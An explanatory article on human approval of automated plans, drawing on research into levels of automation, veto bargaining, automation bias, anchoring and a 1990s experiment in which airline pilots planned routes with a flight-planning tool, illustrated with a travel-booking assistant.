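# Human approval of automated plans: why a final yes or no gives limited control, and what designs give more

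## Where people are asked to decide when a machine does the work

Many automated systems work out a plan or an action and then present it to a person to approve or reject. A flight computer can propose a new route to the crew, hospital software can recommend a dose to a doctor, and a coding agent (a program built on a language model that can run commands) can request a programmer's permission to delete a file. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined such arrangements since the 1970s, at first mostly in aircraft, industrial plants and underwater vehicles. The person usually makes the final decision, but how much control this gives them depends on how much is already settled when the request arrives and on how the request affects their judgement.

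### A work trip with one button

Suppose a traveller types one sentence asking a software assistant to get her to Lisbon for Thursday's client meeting. The assistant reads her calendar, compares fares, and picks an early flight with a change in Madrid and a hotel near the airport. It also drafts a message telling the client when to expect her and another asking a colleague to move a Friday call. Before paying for or sending anything, it shows her a summary above a single button marked "Approve".

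She could have stepped in at five points. Before the search began, she could have set standing rules, such as a price ceiling, no changes of plane, and no messages to clients without asking her. While the plan was taking shape, she could have edited it with the assistant (co-planning) and swapped the hotel for one in the centre. The assistant could have asked her about each booking and each message separately (permission prompts). It could have asked for a single yes or no to everything, as it did here (end-of-process approval). Or it could have booked and sent everything and left her to look it over later (review after execution).

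The last two are easy to confuse because the traveller reviews finished work in both, but she can prevent the booking only by saying no before it is made. Afterwards she can only try to undo it. The hotel may refund her, but the airline may not, and the client has already read the message. Zhu and Cai (2026) build this difference into their scale of delegated authority in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents. The scale runs from recommendation, through reversible action under approval, to direct changes in the world. They also warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

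The approval button covers only a small part of the supervisor's job, as an older division of that job into five roles shows. The engineer Thomas Sheridan identified the roles of people who supervise machines as planning, teaching (giving the machine its instructions), monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, applies them to pilots. Errors can occur in any of these roles. Olson's examples include the Airbus A320 that crashed on approach to Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew tried to enter a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that took the input as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft therefore did something the crew had not chosen, even though they had issued the command themselves. Our traveller planned and taught in one sentence, had nothing to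 monitor, and now has one chance to intervene.

### Levels and stages of automation

The usual vocabulary comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. They lacked the devices and knowledge to build a fully autonomous machine for that environment, so they described intermediate levels of automation that would bring some of the benefits of full autonomy. According to the later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they also wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and they never meant their levels as guidance for designers.

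Most later writers use a condensed list of ten levels. The table paraphrases the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) and applies each level to the trip.

| Level | What the computer does | On the trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The traveller searches and books alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | She sees every flight and hotel for the dates |
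| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | She sees three flights and four hotels |
| 4 | Suggests one | She sees one of each and decides what to do with the suggestion |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | She presses "Approve" and the assistant books |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The assistant books at six o'clock unless she cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It books and sends her the itinerary |
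| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It books; she can ask for the itinerary |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | It books and may or may not tell her |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It books, whatever she wants |

End-of-process approval is level 5 in the original table, but Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the table's title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step". The trip has at least four such steps: a flight, a hotel and two messages. A single button to approve all four is level 5 for the bundle, but that rating leaves out the earlier step in which the assistant narrowed dozens of hotels to one without the traveller taking any part.

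The 1978 table was also more detailed than the condensed list. It split each step into functions and assigned them to the human or the computer. The functions were requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human what happened. In the trip example, the traveller requests options and approves the action, while the assistant gets the options, selects an action, starts it, and tells the traveller what happened.

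Johnson and colleagues use this split to question whether the levels form an ordered scale. Whoever fetches the options may hold more power than whoever chooses among them, if the fetcher can also filter the options and the chooser has no independent way to learn what exists. By that reasoning, a traveller at level 3 who chooses among four hotels from a search she cannot inspect might have less say than a traveller at level 5 who has the full list open beside the button. They propose that designers instead list what each party needs from the other. For an approval, the person needs an action to approve, the reasoning behind it and some indication of the computer's confidence. The computer needs the approval and the constraints on what it may do.

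Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with part of the problem by dividing the work into four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

1. Information acquisition: the assistant collects fares, hotel listings and calendar entries.
2. Information analysis: it works out journey times and ranks the options by cost.
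3. Decision selection: it settles on one flight, one hotel and the wording of two messages.
4. Action implementation: it pays and sends.

The "Approve" button sits between the third stage and the fourth. This seems to be the most useful point the four stages add, because it shows how a system can wait for a person at the last stage and run almost unsupervised through the first three. If the assistant read an out-of-date calendar, the mistake happened at stage one, and the summary on the screen may not show it. The National Research Council had already proposed separate scales for acquiring information and for selecting actions, and had listed filtering among the features of the information scale. In its strongest form, filtering removes from the display everything the system classes as irrelevant.

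The National Research Council also tied the proper level of automation to risk. Handing an aircraft over to another controller has predictable, low-risk consequences. Sending a pilot a clearance is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it wrongly. The Council wanted less automation for these less certain tasks. Booking a refundable hotel and sending a message to a client differ in a similar way, though the user approves both with one button.

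Shneiderman (2020) objects to the single scale for a different reason, which is that it implies more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. An assistant that does all the searching and booking, but works within the traveller's limits and lets her change any item, would score high on both.

### Five roles for the user of an agent

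*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without the user's involvement. Developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. The paper's five levels correspond to five roles for the user. It illustrates each level with the same agent and the same request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

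The operator does the planning and calls on the agent for parts of the work, such as search queries, summaries and code completions. The collaborator edits the agent's draft plan directly, keeps some tasks, hands over others and can take control at any time. In the example, the user keeps the data analysis and gives the agent the reading. The consultant cannot edit the plan or take control but can ask for changes, and the agent asks the consultant questions as it works. The agent contacts the approver only when it meets something it cannot resolve alone, such as a failure, a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval. The observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

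Before submitting the request, the approver can specify which actions will need approval. The agent then shows its plan only for transparency, without asking for comments. Before compiling the final report, it asks the approver to confirm a format it has already chosen, a casual document in bullet points. A consultant might instead have been asked an open question about what the report should contain. If the approver rejects the format, the agent offers others to choose from, which is more than many approval screens provide.

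The trip assistant gives the traveller one button, which makes the traveller an approver. Feng and colleagues think this role suits work with many low-stakes decisions, but they leave open how to keep approvers from slipping into rubber-stamping. They also note that an agent that needs a single easy approval before it can earn money on its own poses much the same risk as one that needs none. This is a reason not to treat an approval step as a safeguard in itself.

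The two numbering schemes are easy to confuse, so using the names of the roles is safer than using the numbers. Level 5 in the condensed Sheridan and Verplank list means that the computer waits for approval, while level 5 for Feng and colleagues means that the agent never asks for it.

### Consent and exception

Aviation research uses two terms to describe who must act. Under management by consent, the system may act only after a person agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless a person stops it. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent.

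In practice, consent and exception differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. If the traveller's phone is off until evening, an assistant that works by consent won't book a flight, while one that works by exception will book a flight she has not seen. Level 5 works by consent, and Level 6, which allows a limited time for a veto, is the clearest example of working by exception.

Management by exception began as advice to factory managers. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace it to the late nineteenth century and quote Frederick Taylor's 1911 recommendation that managers receive condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the unusually good and bad results. Computers later took over the assistant's job. To study how this would work in air traffic control, Dekker and Woods briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on a proposed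 system in which aircraft would choose their own routes, and gave them simulated incidents to resolve together.

The controllers found it hard to justify stepping in early, because doing so reduced the flow of traffic and added to their own workload, and the evidence of trouble might still be thin. But if they waited, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. If a computer flags exceptions instead, its designers have to choose a threshold, and they tend to set it too early or too late. Dekker and Woods distinguish an anomaly, a departure from what the process should be doing, from an exception, a judgement that whoever is in charge is not handling the anomaly well. A delayed flight is an anomaly, while an assistant that keeps rebooking the traveller onto connections she will miss is an exception, which is much harder to write an alarm for.

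Consent avoids the problem of timing because the system stops and waits for an answer. But the system has to request approval every time, and the person answers with the machine's proposal already in view.

### Four ways a judgement can shift

Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than the available evidence warrants, or using it in place of one's own checking. It leads to two kinds of mistake, both of which experimenters have recorded among pilots and clinicians. A commission error is following wrong advice: the traveller approves the early flight although the client's email, open in another window, moved the meeting to Friday. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not report it: no warning about her passport appears, so she does not look at the expiry date. (Olson uses "commission" and "omission" more broadly, for pilots' wrong control actions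 and their failures to act.)

Anchoring is the influence of a first value or proposal on later judgement, even when it is a poor guide. After seeing a hotel at 240 euros a night, the traveller may find 210 cheap, though she would have looked for something near 150 on her own.

Framing means presenting the same choice in different words, units or layouts, which can change what people choose. For example, "nineteen in twenty passengers make this connection" and "one passenger in twenty misses this connection" describe the same change of planes in Madrid.

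### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer who approves 95 out of 100 plans may have read them carefully and found most of them good, or may not have read them at all. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates two factors that both affect the approval rate. Sensitivity (d′) is how well the reviewer tells sound plans from flawed ones, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence the reviewer needs before saying yes.

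Let "yes" mean "approve". A hit is then the approval of a sound plan, and a false alarm is the approval of a flawed one. H is the share of sound plans that the reviewer approves, F is the share of flawed plans that the reviewer approves, and

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.50) is 0, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas assume that the reviewer's impressions of sound plans and of flawed plans form two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′. The criterion, c, is the reviewer's cutoff for saying yes, measured from the midpoint between the curves; a negative c means a leaning towards yes. Studies of inspection or fraud often count a detected fault as the hit instead, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′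 unchanged.

A reviewer might approve 84% of sound plans and 16% of flawed ones in the first week. Z(H) is then 0.99 and Z(F) is −0.99, so d′ is 1.98 and c is 0. Some months later, the reviewer approves 98% of sound plans and 50% of flawed ones. Z(H) is now 2.05 and Z(F) is 0, so d′ is 2.05 and c is about −1.03. Apart from rounding, sensitivity is unchanged, so the reviewer can still tell sound plans from flawed ones as well as before but needs less evidence to approve a plan.

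Whether that matters depends on how common flawed plans are and how much harm they do. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 plans are flawed. In the first week, the reviewer lets 8 of them through and wrongly rejects 152 sound plans. After the shift, the reviewer lets 25 flawed plans through and rejects only 19 sound ones. The share of correct answers has risen from 84% to almost 96%, but the number of flawed plans that go ahead has roughly tripled. On these figures, the looser criterion is the better policy unless letting a flawed plan through does more than about eight times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That is almost certainly true of a plan that wrongly deletes a database, but may well not be true of a hotel booking.

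To calculate any of this, someone has to know which plans were flawed. Experimenters know because they plant the flaws, but an organisation with only a log of approvals usually doesn't. If a reviewer approves everything, H and F are both 1 and Z(1) is infinite, so we cannot tell from the answers whether that person could distinguish a bad plan from a good one.

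## What a yes-or-no answer at the end leaves undecided

Suppose the traveller with the "Approve" button reads every line of the summary, knows what she wants, and would give the same answer however the screen looked. She can still only accept or reject the one plan the assistant chose. Economists and political scientists have studied people in this position since the 1970s, at first mostly voters who had to accept or reject a school budget. Their models show how far an approved proposal can be from what the person wanted.

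### One answer to several questions

A plan that settles k two-way choices is one of 2^k possible plans. The trip involves at least four such choices: an early or late flight, a hotel near the airport or in the centre, a message to the client now or later, and whether to move a Friday call. Those four alone allow 16 plans, and ten choices would allow 1,024. The traveller can approve or reject the one plan she is shown, but neither answer selects any of the other 15.

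Suppose she values each item in euros, compared with leaving it undone. The flight is worth 60 and moving the call 10. The hotel is worth −15, because she would rather find her own, and the message −25, because it promises the client an arrival time she is unsure of. The bundle is worth 30, so she is right to approve it. If she could have answered item by item, she would have approved only the flight and the call, for a total of 70.

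If she just said no, the assistant also would not know whether she objected to the flight or to the message. Asking four separate questions would solve this, but it would interrupt her four times. Some choices also depend on others. For example, a hotel room in Lisbon is no use without a flight.

### The take-it-or-leave-it model

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) presents the standard model of this situation. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a level that the law sets in advance, which may be zero. Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official (the "agenda setter") wants the largest budget that will pass and knows what the voters want, and that the vote happens only once.

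With one reviewer the arithmetic is short. Let v be the outcome she would like best, q the fallback she gets if she refuses, and x the proposal. If she cares only about how far the outcome is from her ideal, she accepts when

|x − v| ≤ |q − v|

When the fallback q is below her ideal v, she accepts anything from q up to 2v − q, which is as far above v as q is below it. Cameron and McCarty (2004) derive this range in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* for a president deciding whether to sign a bill. A proposer who wants more than 2v − q can propose 2v − q and get it, while a proposer whose favourite lies inside the range can propose that favourite and get it.

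The traveller's ideal hotel price is 150 euros a night, because cheaper rooms are shabbier than she wants and she doesn't think more expensive ones are worth the money. If she rejects the plan, she will have to search for a room herself late in the evening, and she expects to end up about as well off as in a 90-euro room. That is 60 euros from her ideal, so she will accept any price from 90 to 210. Her veto rules out a room at 211 euros but doesn't affect where the price falls within that range.

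The model's main lesson is that the worse the fallback, the further a proposal can be from what voters want and still pass. Romer and Rosenthal's example is a highway department that wants to demolish an old bridge and build a new one. The worse the old bridge is, the larger the new bridge voters will approve, although an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give the same best size whatever the old bridge's condition. If the old bridge is bad enough, the voters in the example approve a project that they would all prefer to be smaller.

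They also conclude that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without asking them, because the fallback is then no longer zero. They call this conclusion seemingly perverse. Something similar could be true of the trip. If the assistant were allowed to reserve a refundable room at 140 euros without asking, the traveller would have that room to fall back on, and she would refuse anything above 160.

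Oregon later changed the fallback for its school districts, which provided something close to a test. When Romer and Rosenthal wrote, the amount a district could raise without a vote was based on its 1916 finances and grew by 6% a year, which left many districts with a fallback of zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending in cash terms. *The twilight of the setter?*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, finds that this sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

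Those who have this power do not always use it fully. In a study of 544 New York school districts in 1975–76, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small districts proposed budgets closer to what the median voter wanted.

Applying the model to software is an inference. The model shows what a proposer could obtain, but it isn't evidence that any assistant intends to obtain it. A travel assistant may have no preference for expensive hotels and no idea what its user would tolerate. The range from 90 to 210 still matters when the assistant is only trying to help, because its mistakes can fall anywhere in that range. If it misjudges her taste and picks a room at 205, she will still approve it, since the room is slightly better than starting again.

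The model also makes approval logs harder to interpret. Cameron and McCarty point out that a proposer who knows the reviewer's preferences never makes an offer she would refuse, so vetoes never occur, yet the veto still affects the outcome. A proposer who would have liked 240 euros settles for 210 because she could say no. Her approval rate would be 100%, the same as if she had got her ideal room every time.

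### What it costs to say no

So far, the only consequence of refusing has been that the traveller gets the fallback. In practice she may also have to explain what was wrong, wait for another plan, or tell a colleague that the trip is still unsettled. If avoiding this trouble is worth r euros to her, she accepts when |x − v| ≤ |q − v| + r, and the highest price she will accept rises to 2v − q + r. If r is 20, that price rises from 210 to 230 euros.

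| Her fallback is as good as a room at | Highest price she accepts if refusing is free | Highest price if refusing costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 170 |
| 120 | 180 | 200 |
| 90 | 210 | 230 |
| 60 | 240 | 260 |

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of making it slightly more work to reject an answer. Each of the 2,784 online participants checked ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure "according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand to control the errors. Some participants could reject a figure by marking it incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. The researchers scored seven of the ten tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

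Participants who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections, missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms. In the raw data, they were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). In the paper's statistical models, which adjust for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent, they still made fewer corrections and raised fewer false alarms, but their accuracy was no different. The extra typing seems to have made people more inclined to say yes, though neither result suggests that it made them worse reviewers overall.

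Beck and colleagues call the effect a weak tendency. Their evidence comes from paid online workers copying a number from a table in front of them, and rejecting a finished trip plan could easily take more effort than that. The researchers raise the same question about loan officers who must write a justification whenever they overrule an AI's recommendation, but have no data on it.

The type of error and participants' attitudes to AI mattered more in the experiment. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that rejecting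 a suggestion doesn't create extra work for the person judging it. A software assistant could do something similar by letting the user reject a suggestion with one click and then reworking it itself.

A finished plan may also be harder to reject because someone has already put work into it. This would be the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of money or effort that nobody can recover. It differs from the rejection cost above because an unbiased traveller should count the hour a new plan would take but ignore the hour already spent on the old one.

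By the time an assistant asks for final approval, it has done most of the work itself, so the relevant sunk-cost studies are those in which someone else made the investment. *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* reports eight experiments in which 6,076 participants changed their choices in response to other people's past investments. *Evidence for an Interpersonal Sunk Cost Effect in the absence of Waste* adds four preregistered experiments with 1,481 participants, including scenarios in which the earlier investment could be put to another use.

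People's own mental effort can have a similar effect. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people in a laboratory and 89 online to solve arithmetic problems to advance imaginary projects, each with a stated chance of success. Both groups were more willing to take on a problem if they had already solved one for the same project than if the project was new. But earlier studies of effort had given mixed results, and one well-known finding had failed several direct replications. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the behavioural evidence in general as limited and inconsistent, with most support coming from surveys.

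None of this work studied cases where a machine had made the earlier investment. A traveller who knows that the assistant planned her trip in forty seconds may feel no reluctance to throw the plan away. Reluctance seems more likely if she has spent half an hour answering the assistant's questions.

### What a veto still protects

When refusing is no trouble, a veto blocks any plan worse than the fallback, which is often the protection that matters most. A traveller never has to pay 400 euros for a room, and a programmer can keep the database. But if refusing involves trouble that the traveller values at 20 euros, she will accept a room at 225 euros, which is 75 from her ideal, even though the fallback is only 60 away. The veto also applies only to the plan as a whole, so a harmful item can still pass as part of an otherwise good plan.

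An experiment with language models shows both the protection a veto gives and its limits. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), one model played three representatives, each instructed to get the best result for its own group. One publicly requested a plan, another chose the one plan to offer, and all three voted on it. If any of them voted no, every group received its fallback payoff. The table gives the payoffs in one game.

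| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Never put forward | 57 | 47 | 50 |

The requester voted no because 33 is less than 42, so all three groups got the fallback. Two of the other plans would have left everyone better off, but only the proposer could put them to a vote.

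The final experiment ran 60 such games with each of two versions of the proposer, for a total of 120 offers. The requester vetoed all 83 offers that would have hurt its group, and all 37 offers that helped everyone passed. In every game, the requester had asked for a plan that would have benefited all three groups. No voter voted against its own group's interests, but more than two-thirds of the votes still ended in the fallback. Agreements became more common when the offers changed. When the proposer was told how many groups would gain from each plan, agreements that benefited everyone rose from 6 of the 60 games to 31.

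In an earlier set of games with a different model, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, where no group had a veto, and each left some group worse off. When all three groups had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. These were stylised games between copies of one model with known payoffs, so they illustrate how a veto works but don't measure how people use one.

### Repeated proposals, several options and editing

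Some systems make another proposal after the reviewer refuses one. This does not help the reviewer if the proposer already knows exactly what she wants. Cameron and McCarty describe Primo's proof that such a proposer makes the same offer in every round, because a refusal gives it no reason to concede.

A refusal is more useful when the proposer is unsure what the other person wants. Suppose the assistant does not know whether the traveller's ideal price is 150 or 120 euros. It first offers a room at 200. If she refuses, it concludes that her ideal is 120 and offers 150, the most that such a traveller would accept. A traveller whose ideal is 150 could therefore refuse the 200-euro room, even though she prefers it to her fallback, in the hope of being offered one at 150. If her fallback is 60 euros from her ideal and the first offer is 50 away, refusing is the better choice when the chance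 of getting no second offer is below five in six. Cameron and McCarty call this a strategic veto.

*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that further rounds can also work in the proposer's favour. In its example, scaled to the hotel, the fallback is 90, the traveller's ideal is either 150 or 180, and the proposer would like her to pay 240. The proposer first offers a room at just under 120. A traveller who wants 150 accepts, because the offer is much closer to her ideal than the fallback. A refusal shows that her ideal is 180, and the proposer can then hold out for 240, which she still prefers to 90. If at least three in four travellers want 180, this earns the proposer more than offering everyone 210, the highest price that both kinds would accept. But the paper also finds other equilibria in which the reviewer's private knowledge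 of her own preferences removes most of the proposer's power.

Showing several options can give the reviewer more control within a single round. How much more depends on how good the best option is for her. A choice between rooms at 205 and 210 barely helps the traveller, while a list that includes one at 150 gives her what she wanted, provided she compares the rooms instead of keeping a preselected one. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that a proposer who is unsure of the reviewer's preferences may do best by offering everything between the fallback and its own ideal. This happens when a veto is a serious risk, for instance when more reviewers have ideals close to the fallback than close to the proposer's ideal. As the two sides' preferences become more likely to agree, the risk of a veto falls and the proposer offers a narrower choice.

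A designer who wants users to have real options should probably require the system to show them. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, 2014) starts from the prediction that an official who may offer voters either one budget or two will offer only one. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) finds that a proposer who also designs the information the reviewer receives before deciding does as well with a single offer as with a menu of options. An assistant that writes the summary above its own "Approve" button is in a similar position.

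Editing gives more control than either of these, because it takes away the proposer's exclusive right to decide what the plan contains. Legislatures sometimes protect this right by bringing a bill to the floor under a closed rule, which forbids amendments, and Cameron and McCarty count such bills among their examples of veto bargaining. If the traveller can change the price limit to 150 euros and delete the message to the client, her fallback matters little, because she no longer has to choose between it and the assistant's plan. This assumes that she still wants a 150-euro room after reading a proposal for one at 210 euros.

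## How seeing a proposed plan changes the reviewer's judgement

The veto models assume that a proposal leaves the traveller's ideal price unchanged. Anchoring experiments have given good reason to doubt this since the 1970s, though most of them used single numbers. There is less evidence about whole plans, and the most detailed comes from experiments with one flight-planning tool in the early 1990s.

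### Anchoring and two explanations of it

The best-known demonstration is in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number that came up. Then they asked the participant to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

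An anchor can also come from a person's own half-finished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Others saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The right answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't adjust the result upward enough.

The first explanation of anchoring is insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, moves away from it until the value seems plausible, and stops there. If the traveller thinks a decent room could plausibly cost anything from 120 to 210 euros, she would stop near 210 after seeing a proposal at 240, but near 120 after seeing one at 80.

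Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler gave a different explanation in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). To decide whether 240 euros is too much, the traveller first considers whether it might be about right, which brings to mind facts that fit: Lisbon is busy in spring, the client's office is in an expensive district, and the last cheap hotel was noisy. When she forms her own estimate, those facts are the easiest to recall. On this account, her estimate is high because the evidence she has collected is one-sided, and she never adjusts from 240.

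The two explanations suggest different remedies. More time and effort should help if people stop adjusting too early, but may only produce more one-sided evidence if that is what they recall. In that case, they would do better to look for reasons why the anchor is wrong. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this second remedy in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000) by asking car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The suggested price had less influence on the valuations of experts who first had to argue against it. Both explanations can be true, and a request for approval could easily set off both processes.

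Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, a travel assistant's proposal usually contains information. The assistant has compared more fares than the traveller has, so she should shift her judgement somewhat towards its proposal. The shift is a bias only if she gives the proposal more weight than it deserves. The clearest way to test for this is to show people proposals that the experimenter knows to be poor.

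### What a plan settles besides a number

A plan can anchor a reviewer's judgement even when it contains no number she would dispute. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for help getting to Lisbon for a meeting, and it proposes a flight and a hotel. If she had planned the trip herself, she might first have asked the client whether a video call would do. With an itinerary in front of her, she considers whether it is acceptable instead of whether she needs to travel.

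The itinerary also affects which alternatives she looks for. She is more likely to consider a later flight or a different hotel near the airport than travelling the day before and seeing a second client. It also affects when she stops looking, because a reviewer can stop as soon as nothing seems wrong, while someone planning from scratch has to continue until there is a plan. These effects can occur even if she doesn't trust the assistant very much.

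These effects are plausible, but they don't follow from the wheel-of-fortune result, so they needed testing on people making real plans. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked how computer-generated plans change which data people explore, which alternative routes they try and how they evaluate those routes.

### Thirty pilots and three versions of a tool

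The participants were 30 male airline pilots from eight major airlines, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each had to decide what an aircraft already in flight should do about bad weather ahead. The tool displayed a map with current weather and a one-hour forecast, and it calculated fuel and arrival times for up to four routes. Layton and colleagues randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

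- In the sketching version, pilots drew routes by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in the fuel, times and recommended altitudes.
- In the on-request version, they could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits.
- In the automatic version, they had both of these tools, but the computer displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began. It used default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation.

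Every pilot could therefore draw his own route. The sessions lasted three hours, about half of which was training. The pilots talked aloud as they worked through the same four cases in the same order.

| Case | What the computer suggested by default | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | North of the storm and close to it; a reasonable route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
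| 2. Oakland to Joliet | North, with tailwinds; the best direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms; a poor route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | North; slightly quicker, but the storm was drifting that way | 5 | 5 | 7 |

*Pilots out of ten who chose the suggested route (cases 1 and 3) or the suggested direction (cases 2 and 4).*

#### The same storm seen from closer up

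In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. Nearly everyone with access to a computer-generated route took it, while six of the ten who had to sketch their own route stayed farther from the storm. The difference in final routes was statistically significant (p < 0.004). Four of the sketching pilots also worked out routes both north and south of the storm, which none of the other 20 did.

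The recordings suggest why. Pilots who sketched had to choose one leg at a time. When they zoomed in at a navigation point north of the storm to choose the next leg, they saw that turning towards the destination would take them close to the forecast storm. This led them to consider that the forecast might be wrong, with remarks such as "If the system moved further north and the thunderstorms started to pop up". All but two of the pilots in the other groups looked at the suggested route on the national map, often without displaying the airways, and concluded that it looked fine. One of them had asked the computer for a route himself, and was satisfied that "I can get by with the constraints I placed on it".

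Layton and colleagues object to calling this overreliance because the word does not explain what happened. Sketching made some pilots look at a part of the map that raised a question, and the others had no need to look there. The pilots who sketched were not obviously more suspicious of computers. For the traveller, the summary "one change, Madrid" is rather like the national map. If she had booked the connection herself, she would have seen that she had 45 minutes to make it.

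The researchers had predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not noticed that this applied to their own first case. They remark that they had behaved like the pilots in the automatic group. All the routes chosen were reasonable, so in this case the suggestion changed how pilots judged the problem but did not lead to a bad decision.

#### A poor suggestion

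Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer would be wrong. Thunderstorms as high as 43,000 feet covered a large area between Cheyenne and San Antonio, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer treated the forecast as fact. With its strictest limits, it found an eastern route between two large storms that could grow and merge. The route also passed very close to where an intense storm was forecast. With slightly looser limits, the computer would have found a better route to the west.

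One pilot in the sketching group, three in the on-request group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same 30 pilots by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, compares the automatic group with the sketching group in its often-repeated statement that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment".

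Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the on-request group. But several pilots in the automatic group still reached the wrong answer, in much the same way. They noted the eastern suggestion, produced a western route for comparison, and opened the turbulence display. It showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the western route, so they rejected that route. They had no other candidate in mind, so they went back to the eastern one without considering what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved or grew.

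One pilot compared the suggested route with the original for time and fuel before looking at the weather. He then sketched a western route, rejected it because of the turbulence, and accepted the suggestion. When the researchers interviewed him afterwards, he said he would prefer to go west.

The proposed plan seems to have determined when pilots stopped searching. They checked the western route directly for faults but kept the eastern one, which was already on the screen, without the same check. Anchoring in the narrower sense may have played a part, though we cannot tell from the recordings whether pilots recalled evidence in favour of the eastern route or adjusted too little away from it. The recordings do show that looking at an alternative was not enough, so an approval screen that requires a user to open one other option before pressing "Approve" might achieve less than its designer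 hopes.

#### The cases where suggestions helped

In the second case, pilots did better with the computer's help. The storm seemed smaller to the south, but there were headwinds on that side and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketching pilots, though experienced professionals, went south, on routes that used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group never looked at the winds. Everyone in the automatic group went north (p < 0.044 for the difference between groups).

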